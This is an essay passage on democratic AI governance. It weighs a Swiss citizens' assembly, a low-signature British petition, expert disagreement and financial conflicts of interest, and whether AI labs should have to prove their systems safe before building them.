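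EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly of 40 people in French-speaking Switzerland that produced 20 proposals. A group that size can have a good discussion but is too small to measure public opinion. If 55% of the population would support a proposal after the same discussion, a random group of 40 would fail to give it a majority about three times in ten. An assembly's reasons are therefore more useful to a legislature than its vote count.

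People left out of an assembly may not accept its decisions as their own. There is also little sign that the public is demanding one. Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*, a British petition for an assembly with binding powers, closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures. Most petitions go unnoticed, so the low count isn't evidence that the public opposes an assembly.

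### When experts disagree or have a stake

Leaving the choice of means to experts works only if they can say which means will succeed. AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk differ greatly, and nobody can check them against a record of past cases, as we can with weather forecasts. In *Authority and Expertise*, the philosopher Daniel Viehoff argues that citizens in a diverse society often have reason to trust different experts, or no reason to adopt a policy of obeying any, in which case no expert has authority over everyone.

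Many of the experts also have a financial interest in AI policy. Researchers at AI companies may own shares that would lose value if the government stopped their work, and safety organisations raise money by warning of danger. These interests are a reason not to let either group decide alone, though they don't make either group wrong.

Even experts with no money at stake may see risks differently from the public. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues cite research on other technologies in which experts were particularly tolerant of risks from their own field. They warn that limiting the debate to the most knowledgeable people could exclude those who see the most danger. In their own surveys, students who had taken an AI course supported using AI more than the public did, but they did not support regulating it more.

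None of this makes the public a better judge of the probability. People whose estimates of the risk fell sharply once they saw some examples of rare events can't settle a question that experts can't. But they can help decide whether, in the meantime, labs must show that a system is safe before they build it or critics must show that it is dangerous before anyone stops the labs. That choice depends on whether it is worse to delay a useful technology by mistake or to allow a deadly one, and experts have no special authority on that.

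In both the Future of Life Institute and AI Policy Institute surveys, large majorities would require the labs to prove their systems are safe. A legislator should take that seriously, but should also find out whether the majorities hold when the question mentions the possible downsides of waiting for that proof. Specialists would still have to define what counts as proof, preferably ones with no financial stake in the labs.
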